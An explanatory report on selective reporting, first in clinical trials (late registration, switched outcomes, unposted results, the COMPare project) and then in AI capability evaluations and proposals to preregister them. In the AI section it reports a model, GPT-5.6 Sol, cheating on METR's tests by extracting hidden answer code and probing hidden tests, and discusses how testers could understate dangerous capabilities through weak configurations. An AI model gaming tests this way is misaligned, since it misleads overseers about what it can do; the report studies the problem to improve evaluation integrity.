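A sponsor can defeat the purpose of a registry in at least three ways. It can register a trial after it ends, publish a different primary outcome from the one it registered, or never post the results. Researchers have measured how often each happens, mostly by comparing registry entries with journal articles by hand.

### Late registration

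Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect*, examined 559 randomized trials published between 2011 and 2015. Only four (0.7%) had no registry entry, but many of the entries could not be used to check the published article. In 92 cases (16.5%), the investigators registered after the study was complete, when they could already have seen the results. Another 74 entries (13.2%) named no clear primary outcome. The remaining 389 trials (70%) had registered a clear primary outcome before the study was complete, which could be compared with the one in the article.

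The 0.7% is probably too low, because the team searched for articles with words related to registries and would have missed many that never mentioned one. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 362 trials published from 2017 to 2021 in 12 journals on digestive and liver disease, and found no valid registration for 50 of them (14%). Of those 50, 41 appeared in the ten journals that required registration. Of the 312 registered trials, 63 (20%) were registered late. Companies registered 93% of their trials on time, compared with 73% for nonprofit funders.

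Leading journals are stricter, but they also publish some trials that were registered late. In *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting*, Fleming, Koletsi and colleagues (2015) checked 137 trials published in five of these journals in the second half of 2013: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Fifteen (11%) had been registered late, although the editors' rule had been in effect for eight years when they were published.

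### Changed primary outcomes

Of the 389 trials Chen and colleagues examined, 130 (33.4%) had changed at least one primary outcome by the time of publication. In 66 of them, the article left out the registered outcome or no longer identified it as primary. In 40 it introduced a new one, and in 17 it used a different time point, as the migraine company did. Chen and colleagues accepted any registration made before the study ended, so some investigators may have seen early data before they named an outcome.

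Other studies give similar rates on average, but their results vary widely. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 of these studies and found that a median of 31% of trials deviated from their registered primary outcome. The median rose to 41% in studies that used only outcomes registered in advance. A higher figure is to be expected there, because a sponsor that registers late, or edits its entry after seeing the data, can make the entry match the article.

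*Discrepancy review* quotes a newer pooled estimate based on more than 6,000 publications, mostly in medicine. By that estimate, an average of 29% to 37% of studies deviate in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% in a secondary outcome. Rates vary widely, and the expected range for primary outcomes in a new batch of studies is 10% to 68%.

These rates are lower than the 62% that Chan and colleagues found in Danish trials from before registration, but the two aren't comparable. Chan's team had the full protocols, which usually describe outcomes in more detail than a registry entry does, so there were more details from which a trial could depart. Many deviations can't be detected from a registry. In 120 of Fleming's 137 trials (88%), the article described which patients the analysis included, but the registry entry did not. If the sponsor of one of those trials had decided at the last minute to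 leave out the dropouts, the registry would not have shown it.

### Whether the changes favor the treatment

None of the 76 articles with a changed primary outcome in Shang's sample explained the change. Shang and colleagues judged that the change favored a statistically significant result in 32 (57.1%) of the 56 trials that had registered on time. When an article omitted an outcome and its result was unknown, they assumed that the result had not been significant. Eight studies in Jones's review also looked at the direction of the changes, and in the median study half of the changes favored significance.

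These percentages are hard to interpret without a benchmark. About half of the trials in Fleming's sample had a significant primary outcome, so an investigator who swapped outcomes at random would often end up with a significant one. Fleming and colleagues found significant results in 12 of the 25 trials with a deviation (48%) and in 55 of the 112 without one (49%). With only 25 trials in the first group, a moderate bias could go undetected, but the comparison shows no sign of a large one.

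Chen and colleagues instead compared the size of the reported benefits. They expressed each result as an odds ratio (OR), the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so that a lower number means a larger benefit. They then calculated

ratio = OR in trials that changed their primary outcome / OR in trials that did not

and got 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.96. If a typical trial without a change reported an odds ratio of 0.80, a typical trial with one would report about 0.67. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 16% larger effect and say that it held up in their other analyses.

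The 16% figure depends on the 74 trials with more than two arms. Without them, the ratio moved to 0.96 (0.83 to 1.11), which is compatible with no difference. They were 22% of the trials but supplied 43% of the comparisons between treatments. Trials with many arms offer more results to choose from, so the bias may be real and concentrated there, but the 16% figure shouldn't be applied to two-arm trials.

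Company-funded trials don't seem to depart from their registrations more often than other trials. Among the trials for which Chen and colleagues could calculate an effect, the primary outcome had changed in 20% of those with commercial funding and 37% of those with public funding. Eight of the nine studies in Jones's review that compared funders found no significant difference, and the ninth found that company trials matched their registrations more often. Large companies employ people to keep registry entries in order, which many university investigators have to do themselves.

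### The COMPare project

Most of these studies came out years after the trials they criticized. A group at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine tried to correct the record while the articles were still new. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes how the group checked every trial published between October 19 and November 30, 2015, in the five journals Fleming had studied. The group looked for a protocol dated before each trial began, and used the registry entry if it found none.

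The COMPare team judged articles against CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing. Under CONSORT, authors should report every planned outcome and declare and explain any change made after the trial started. The team counted a change as correctly reported if the article disclosed it, whatever the reason for the change. Whenever an article fell short, the team sent the journal a letter for publication and posted its own coding online.

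| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *Annals* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 58 | 23 |

In all, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a letter, including some whose only fault was a missing secondary outcome. Fewer trials had serious faults. Thirteen (19%) left a primary outcome out of the article entirely. Articles reported 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without declaring them, an average of 5.4 per trial.

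NEJM rejected every letter. Its editors said they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that they lacked the space to print every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The last point has some merit, because a pre-trial protocol was available for 19 of the journal's 22 trials, but each comparison took COMPare's researchers between one and seven hours, which is more than most doctors will spend on an article. The argument about space is weaker, since the same 22 articles reported 63 undeclared outcomes.

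*JAMA* also rejected every letter from COMPare, calling them repetitive and short on detail. It said that it would not ordinarily consider letters that only noted a mismatch with the registry, and that errors in registry entries were more a matter for the people who oversee registries. COMPare's later letters gave more detail, but *JAMA* rejected those too. *The Lancet* published 16 of the 20 letters it received from COMPare, after an average delay of 150 days, and left the trial investigators to reply.

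*Annals* gave the most substantial defense. Its editors wrote that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship". They considered registry entries often vague or out of date, said they relied on protocols instead, and warned readers not to trust COMPare's assessments. They were right that many registry entries are poor; Chen found 74 unclear ones. However, none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so readers could not repeat the editors' check. COMPare asked for one protocol that the trial's article had described as available on request, but the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

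In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyze replies from 20 teams of trial investigators. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, said it had listed its outcomes and published its analysis plan before anyone was unblinded. If so, it couldn't have chosen the outcomes based on their results. The COMPare team answered that the article should still have disclosed the change in outcomes, and that public records from around the same time listed conflicting sets of outcomes for the trial.

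Another team had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years and objected that COMPare treated every time point as a separate outcome. That rule makes sense when a company reports week 8 and leaves out week 12, but this team had reported all of its time points in a table, and COMPare still recorded 21 unplanned outcomes. The investigators in REEACT, a trial of computerized therapy, complained in *Final response from the authors on the integrity of outcome reporting* that COMPare had judged them on the *BMJ* article alone, when their full public report had a chapter on changes to the protocol. The *BMJ* nevertheless printed a correction, the only formal correction to outcome reporting that any of the 58 letters produced.

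COMPare made the stronger case about what the articles contained. Its critics had every reason to look for mistakes, yet the team conceded only two coding errors among 756 deviations. It also followed its own rule by declaring two outcomes that it had added to its study at the end. But COMPare deliberately did not judge whether a deviation was justified or had changed a trial's conclusion, so we can't tell from its counts how many of the 58 articles misled anyone. The editors could have accepted that most of the deviations were harmless and still asked authors to disclose them, which would usually take a sentence or two.

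In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication alongside their trials. Lewis's *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* presents this as a response to COMPare's findings, but *Annals* told reporters it had already planned the change. COMPare welcomed the rule as a clear improvement. The team had hoped to keep checking new trials after the first six weeks, but gave up because the work was so heavy and journals rejected most of its letters.

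### Who checks before publication

A switched outcome would be easier to catch before the article appears, when the journal can still demand a change. In *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013) surveyed researchers, 676 of whom had reviewed a trial for a journal in the previous two years. Only 232 (34%) had looked at the registry. Of those 232, 89% reported mentioning deviations to the journal, and 20% advised against accepting the article.

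Of the reviewers who hadn't checked the registry, about a third said the manuscript had no registration number, a third said they lacked time, and a quarter thought the registry wouldn't be useful. Thirteen assumed that the journal had already checked. The 676 reviewers also disagreed about who should compare the manuscript with its registration, with 31% naming the academic editor, 26% the managing editor and 25% the reviewer.

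The survey dates from 2012, and just over a third of those invited gave usable answers. People who cared about registries were probably more likely to reply, so the true share of reviewers who checked the registry may have been lower. Journals could send reviewers a link to the registry entry, which was the most popular suggestion among respondents who thought reviewers should do the checking. *Discrepancy review* tests whether peer review can feasibly include a comparison of the paper with its registry entry.

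### Results that sponsors never post

When a trial's results aren't public, readers can't compare them with the registered plan. In 2020, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* that 4,209 trials were due to post results under US law. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and for 41% within the one-year deadline. Companies complied more often than universities and other nonprofit sponsors.

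The latest official figure is a little better. An internal FDA analysis found that 29.6% of the trials that had to post results had not done so, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. The two analyses may define an overdue trial slightly differently, so the improvement since 2020 is uncertain. The reminders that the FDA sent in March 2026 covered more than 3,000 trials (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*). Some of the sponsors who received them had submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality review.

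Missing results are much easier to detect than switched outcomes, because a computer can check a trial's completion date and whether its results field is empty. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, does this for every trial covered by the American law. It lists overdue trials, ranks sponsors, and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. Its makers say they built it because the FDA wasn't publicly tracking compliance.

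### Enforcement in practice

The FDA rarely goes beyond a private warning. By April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Columbia Gorge News reported that none of them had led to a civil penalty. In July, the FDA's table still showed no fines against the eight recipients of formal notices, who included companies, a foundation and two doctors. If the two October letters Russo reported were also formal notices, the total is ten in more than five years.

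The small number of formal notices could mean that most sponsors post their results after a private warning, or that the FDA seldom follows up. Public notices do seem to get a reaction, since the FDA's table lists a response letter for six of the eight, dated three to ten months after the notice. But the FDA sent only 232 warnings in 13 years, and more than 3,000 trials had missing or incomplete results at one time, so until the mass reminder of 2026, a sponsor that ignored its deadline could reasonably expect to hear nothing.

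Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a group that promotes access to medicines, petitioned the FDA to publish its private warnings and start imposing fines. The FDA (2024) replied that it took its enforcement role seriously. It agreed to publish the warnings but refused the request for fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

The agency may have sensible reasons for restraint, since fining a small university team could cost more in legal work than it brings in. But it doesn't lack the information to issue fines, because the registry shows which trials are overdue and who is responsible for them. COMPare sent journal editors similar information about switched outcomes, and most of its letters went unpublished. Registration lets outsiders find both failures, but editors and officials still decide whether to correct an article or fine a sponsor,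 and they have seldom done so.

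## Where AI evaluations leave room to choose a favorable result

The migraine company could read one registered outcome four ways. An AI developer usually has many more options, and rerunning an automated test with a different prompt may take only minutes.

### The choices in one test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed, a skill that a novice would need to make a biological weapon. The developer has to make at least ten choices to get a result, and a full set of these choices is called a configuration. One choice is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test.

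| Choice | Makes the model look more capable | Makes the model look less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A version without safety training | The public version, which refuses many questions |
| Tasks | Tasks similar to the training data | Unfamiliar or nearly impossible tasks |
| Prompt | The best of many prompts | The first prompt anyone wrote |
| Harness | Tools and a memory of earlier steps | No tools and no memory |
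| Computing budget | Room for long reasoning | A tight limit |
| Attempts | Success if any of ten attempts works | One attempt |
| Comparator | Novices without help | Experts, or novices with good search tools |
| Scoring | Partial credit, or an easy answer format | Credit only for a complete answer |
| Exclusions | Leave out refusals and crashed runs | Count them as failures |
| Threshold | A low bar | A high bar |

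The comparator and the threshold change what a reader concludes from a model's score, though not the score itself. A drug company usually gains from a weak comparator, but a developer that hopes to find no uplift gains from a strong one. If the control group already has last year's chatbot, the new model will add less to what the group can do, even though OpenAI's High threshold concerns help beyond the tools of 2021.

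The score depends on which version of the model a company tests, because safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous questions. A refusal lowers the score even if the model knows the answer. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, most AI companies report test results from either before or after they add such protections, but not both.

The number of attempts allowed can also have a large effect on the score. A model that solves a task on one try in ten scores 10% on average with a single attempt, but 65% if any success in ten independent attempts counts (1 − 0.9^10). The second figure better reflects the danger from an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked.

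Small handicaps also compound. In an illustration from *Frontier Lag*, nine settings that each reduce a model's ability by 5% leave it with 63% of that ability, and nine that each reduce it by 10% leave it with 39%. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the settings act independently. Still, a tester could badly understate a model's ability through choices that each look reasonable.

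### Two opposite interests

A developer launching a product wants high scores. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, lists several ways to get them. A developer can report only the benchmarks on which its system does well, test the system on data it was trained on, name rivals only when the comparison is favorable, or pick the most flattering metric. Drug companies made weak drugs look effective in similar ways.

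Near a capability threshold, the same developer may want a low score, because a high one could force it to delay the model or pay for more safeguards. According to GovAI, one justification for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite was that the old version's burdensome consequences gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is therefore closer to the reporting of harms in clinical trials, a parallel that Carro and colleagues also draw. A developer that gives its model a poor harness will find little danger, just as a sponsor that asks patients few questions about side effects will find few side effects. Neither has to search its results for a favorable one, because a careless test tends to produce it.

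The two interests can also conflict. In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI advertised the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking test also used in its safety assessment. Customers pay for models that are good at computer security and AI research, so a developer that understates those skills gives up a selling point. Skill with pathogens probably earns a developer much less, so the temptation to understate it may be stronger.

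### Keeping the lowest of ten runs

Suppose a model can solve 50% of the tasks in a very large pool, and the developer has set its threshold at 45%. The model is over the threshold, but the developer doesn't know that yet. It draws 100 tasks at random and runs the test once. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five percentage points. The threshold is one standard error below the true rate, and on a bell curve a result falls at least that far below about 16% of the time.

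Now suppose the developer runs the test ten times, with 100 new tasks each time, and reports only the lowest score. The probability that all ten scores are above the threshold is 0.841^10, or about 18%, so the lowest score will fall below it about 82% of the time. A useless drug can appear to work on one of many outcomes for the same reason.

The probabilities also depend on whether a score of exactly 45 counts as reaching the threshold. The bell curve is an approximation, and an exact calculation puts the chance that a single run falls short at 14% if 45 counts and 18% if it doesn't. For the lowest of ten runs, the chances are 77% and 87%.

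On average, the lowest of the ten scores would be about 42% and the highest about 58%. The developer could put 58% in its advertising and 42% in its safety report, and both would be real scores from the same model.

A larger test leaves less room for luck.

| Tasks in each run | One run falls below 45% | Lowest of ten runs falls below 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 82% |
| 400 | 2% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

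Averaging the ten runs of 100 tasks would work as well as one run of 1,000, so the developer in the example already has the data for a reliable answer. The figures are for runs that each use different tasks. If the developer reused the same 100 tasks, the scores would probably vary less, because the model would tend to solve the same ones each time.

Developers have tested many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and kept the best. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each AI model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let companies test unreleased versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate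 leaderboard for images.

If each version's measured rating includes some luck, the expected value of the highest is above the expected value of any one chosen at random:

E[max(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)] > E[*r*ₖ]

To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had performed about equally well in internal tests. Those versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

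The site's operator, Arena, replied that the two identical copies differed by no more than the margin of error. That is true, but it supports the point about luck, because a company that could keep the higher score would benefit from that error. Arena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. The gain that Singh and colleagues simulated depended on how much they assumed the versions would vary, and their paper gives it as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. Arena also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test as many versions as it liked, subject to capacity.

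Both sides had a stake in the argument. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

Retesting on new data removes the advantage of picking a lucky result. If the developer in the example had to rerun its lowest-scoring test on 100 new tasks, the chance of a score below 45% would fall back to 16%. Arena promised a rule of this kind. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, its score would stay provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

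New votes can't correct for a difference between the version tested and the version released. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized to appeal to human voters, according to a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. They added the standard public version to the site separately.

Results can also differ between configurations by much more than chance would explain. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate toward an unrelated number one has just seen. She combined nine models, three background instructions, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions, and two rules for handling unusual answers. That makes 2,430 configurations,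 each of which a researcher could defend.

On the study's index, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning their estimates moved away from the number they were shown, to above 1. A researcher could have picked configurations to support the claim that models are anchored like people or the claim that they aren't anchored at all.

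The range overstates how much freedom a developer has when testing one product. Some of it may reflect real differences among the nine models, and a developer testing only one of them would have 270 configurations to choose from. Some of the other choices, such as which of the five questions to use, arguably define different tests. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative, and it doesn't involve dangerous capabilities. But a developer's staff could run 270 configurations of an automated test without much trouble, and an outsider would see only the one they reported.

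### One model, several scores

The scoring rule alone can change a result by a factor of more than 20. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also put code in its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

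| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule can be defended. METR normally counts cheating as failure because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task. The case for counting it as success is that finding a hole in a test environment takes skill that safety testers have reason to worry about. Excluding the cheating attempts seems neutral, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

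Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, under METR's usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR already had that rule, so nobody could reasonably suspect it of choosing the 11.3-hour figure after seeing the alternatives. It also published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. METR relied instead on other scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend in AI, to conclude that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves AI.

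The harness can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. Sol scored only 7.8% on it, and OpenAI looked for the reason. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

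OpenAI had a good argument for the change, because its products use both settings and a test without them understates what customers get. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also had a good reason for its original harness, which lets readers compare different companies' models under the same conditions. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra with and without the change and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table shows four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

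| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester could have reported anything from 17.5% to 99.9% for the same model on the same benchmark. The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six results. OpenAI used 99.9% in its launch announcement.

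Readers then spread a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which was unfair because only Sol's score came from the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW, a technology news site, acknowledged making the same mistake in its launch coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

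OpenAI examined the harness because Sol's score was puzzlingly low. A developer would have less reason to look for a fault if its model scored puzzlingly low on a test of weapons knowledge, because a low score would save the developer trouble and expense.

### What published reports leave out

Readers could allow for these choices if developers described them fully. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the chemical and biological sections of three safety reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what an outside expert needs to know to interpret such evaluations. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

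Seven of the 23 criteria were not met by any report, even in part. No report gave an example question or a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's ability, and none specified what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion about the model.

If a developer doesn't say what score would have worried it, readers can't tell whether any score would have. This is like running a drug trial without a rule for success. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" internally. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how it would combine results from several tests into a verdict.

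Google DeepMind left another gap by comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. This showed steady progress but gave readers little idea of how dangerous the model was. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons is inexact because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

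The answer format also affected whether readers could see a difference between models. In a virology test, OpenAI asked its models to pick the one correct answer from a list, and o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format produced higher scores but hid o3's improvement, possibly because both models were already near the highest score the format allowed. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored any official advice.

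The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers' reports were probably worse. The three are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. Developers may have held back some details for security or to keep test questions out of future training data. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers could censor the sensitive parts of an example question and show the full methods to an independent reviewer.

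### Whether developers have gamed a threshold

Showing that a choice can change a score is much easier than showing that a developer made the choice for that reason. There seems to be no public case like Study 329, in which internal documents show a developer picking a configuration to keep a model under a threshold. In the best-documented case of selection, Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena, the company sought a high score rather than a low one.

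Some evidence suggests that developers have understated dangerous capabilities, whatever their motives. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not drawing out their models' full abilities. It also said the companies shared too little for outsiders to judge how large the shortfall was.

But testers with no threshold to avoid crossing make similar mistakes. Of the academic articles on reasoning models that *Frontier Lag* examined in full, only about 21% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Most of the papers in its sample tested models well behind the best available. The audit did not establish why, but limited access and slow publication are plausible explanations. A developer in a hurry could also produce a weak test unintentionally.

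Changes to the threshold are also hard to interpret. On April 2, 2026, about five weeks after publishing its rewritten policy, Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. The company said that readers had found the wording unclear and that the revision did not significantly change the policy's substance. That may well be right, but while outsiders can compare the two wordings, they can't see which test results Anthropic already had when it chose the new one.

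OpenAI's costly Critical rating for Astra is evidence that developers don't always find a way to stay below the threshold. However, a developer has little room to give a favorable rating to a model that can break into a hardened browser. In the invented example, a model that solved 80% of the tasks would almost never score below 45%, even on the lowest of ten runs. A developer has the most room to choose when a model is close to the threshold, and Astra's rating provides little evidence about those cases.

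The lack of a proven case of selective reporting in AI evaluations is weak evidence of good behavior, because outsiders have had few ways to find one. People who exposed selective reporting in drug trials used files from ethics committees, the FDA and court cases, but no comparable public collection of AI test plans exists.

Independent testers see more than the public does, but they may not be free to report all of it. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

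## Existing schemes for preregistering AI evaluations

An outside tester like METR can't always decide what it publishes, but it can settle its methods before the developer hands over the model. A British government body said in 2024 that it did this, and researchers have since proposed ways for developers and academics to do the same. Other proposals are easy to confuse with preregistration but cover only the report that a tester writes afterwards, as CONSORT does for drug trials.

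### Approval before the model arrives

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes how it prepared its tests in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Companies sometimes gave it a model shortly before launch. Even its quickest round of tests, which is fully automated, takes one to two weeks including checks and reporting. The institute therefore wrote, reviewed and approved its experiments before it began setting up the model. It also approved a draft of the report at this stage, before it had any results.

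The plan had four parts. The first gave the background, including how the ability being tested could lead to harm. The second described the tasks, comparators, scoring and analysis. The third set guidelines for elicitation, and the fourth laid out the form of the results, including the headline claims staff expected to make. The plan left out final prompts, tools and settings because staff had to try them on the model first.

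The institute put "preregistration" in quotation marks, and its reasons for approving plans early were mostly practical. Early approval saved time during the test and gave research directors and outside advisers a chance to object while changes were still possible. The post doesn't mention publishing the plans or giving dated copies to outsiders, and it has no rule for departures from them. Readers therefore couldn't check the institute's reports against its plans. The plans could still have stopped staff from choosing a new comparator after seeing a score, and the institute had no model of its own to sell.

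The plans also did not specify which results would put a model over a capability threshold. The institute hoped eventually to define these in advance, but in 2024 it was still working towards that.

It is unclear whether the institute still works this way. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, published guidance for outside testers that repeats the institute's description almost word for word. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls preregistration best practice, but only in the glossary, and none of the steps in the main text includes filing a plan.

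### Prompts that nobody can fix in advance

A drug company can set the dose before a trial begins. But if an AI tester commits to a prompt before trying it, the prompt may work poorly with the new model and lead the tester to underestimate what it can do. That is the most worrying error in a test for dangerous abilities. A tester who keeps adjusting the prompt, though, can stop as soon as they get a score they like.

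The network's guidance deals with this by dividing the tasks. Testers explore with a few tasks, typically two to five, and use 70% to 80% of the total to tune prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score and don't look at them until tuning is over. They should also record every change, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they rejected.

This protects against a score that is too high because the tester fitted the prompt to particular tasks, but much less against a score that is too low. A developer that stops tuning after an hour will get a poor result on the final tasks without breaking the rule, although readers could see from an accurate log how little it had tried.

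Holding tasks back also makes the final score less precise. The hypothetical developer in the laboratory example had 100 tasks and might keep 25 for the end under this rule, which would double the standard error to ten percentage points. A model with a true success rate of 50% on such tasks would then score below the 45% threshold about 35% of the time on a single run, up from 16%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of tasks could hold back a larger share.

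The guidance applies to automated tests with ready-made tasks. It leaves uplift studies, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results to other documents, so it barely covers how a company should draw conclusions from a score.

### PREP-Eval's six phases

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, covers an evaluation from the first question to the final report. The table applies it to the invented laboratory test.

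| Phase | What the tester does | In the laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose and the criteria for success | Find out whether the model reaches 45%, which would trigger safeguards |
| 2. Evaluation design | Chooses and justifies the method and the analysis | Ten runs of 100 new tasks each, averaged |
| 3. Project plan | Sets the timeline and resources, then lodges the plan (step 3.2) | Lodge the plan on June 1 |
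| 4. Data collection | Runs pilots, then the full test | A pilot shows that the scoring program rejects some correct answers, so staff repair it |
| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, runs the planned analysis and checks it | The average is 49%, so the model has reached the threshold |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Writes the report and explains any deviations (step 6.4) | File the report beside the plan, with a note on the repair |

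A sensible protocol has to allow changes like the repair in phase 4. PREP-Eval also lets testers adjust the analysis plan in phase 5, after a first look at the data, which is riskier. In the migraine trial, the company could have used this step to move from week 12 to week 8. Carro and colleagues consider deviations completely acceptable if the tester can explain them clearly, and they rely on the original plan to show readers what changed.

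That works only if someone outside can read the original plan. Under PREP-Eval, the tester may publish the plan or share it privately with a review board or another trusted party, depending on the context and content of the evaluation. Carro and colleagues argue, however, that a public plan discourages testers from running the test before registering it. If reviewers can ask for changes to the plan, a tester's finished results may no longer fit it. This is a stronger deterrent for a two-year trial than for an automated test, which a developer could rerun with the changes.

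The paper has six worked cases. Five apply the protocol to existing studies, and the sixth, a choice between two face recognition systems, is hypothetical. The case closest to a safety test covers all six phases of the protocol. It uses a study that searched for prompts that made GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, produce false statements. Carro and colleagues had to reconstruct the study's plan from published material, and they warn that they may have misread some details in cases like this. Reconstructing a plan can show what a paper left out, but not whether registering the plan beforehand would have restrained the researchers.

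Two of PREP-Eval's ten authors, Carlos Mougan and Wout Schellaert, work at the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. They wrote in a personal capacity, and the paper says its views aren't necessarily the Commission's, so PREP-Eval shouldn't be read as a preview of European policy.

Carro and colleagues intended PREP-Eval for smaller teams and doubt that it covers everything a large lab must do for a frontier model. They also say that it doesn't suit very short deadlines or well-established routine tests. This seriously limits its use for a developer, because many of a developer's tests are routine and the rest may have to fit into the weeks before a launch. PREP-Eval also doesn't cover the decision to release a model.

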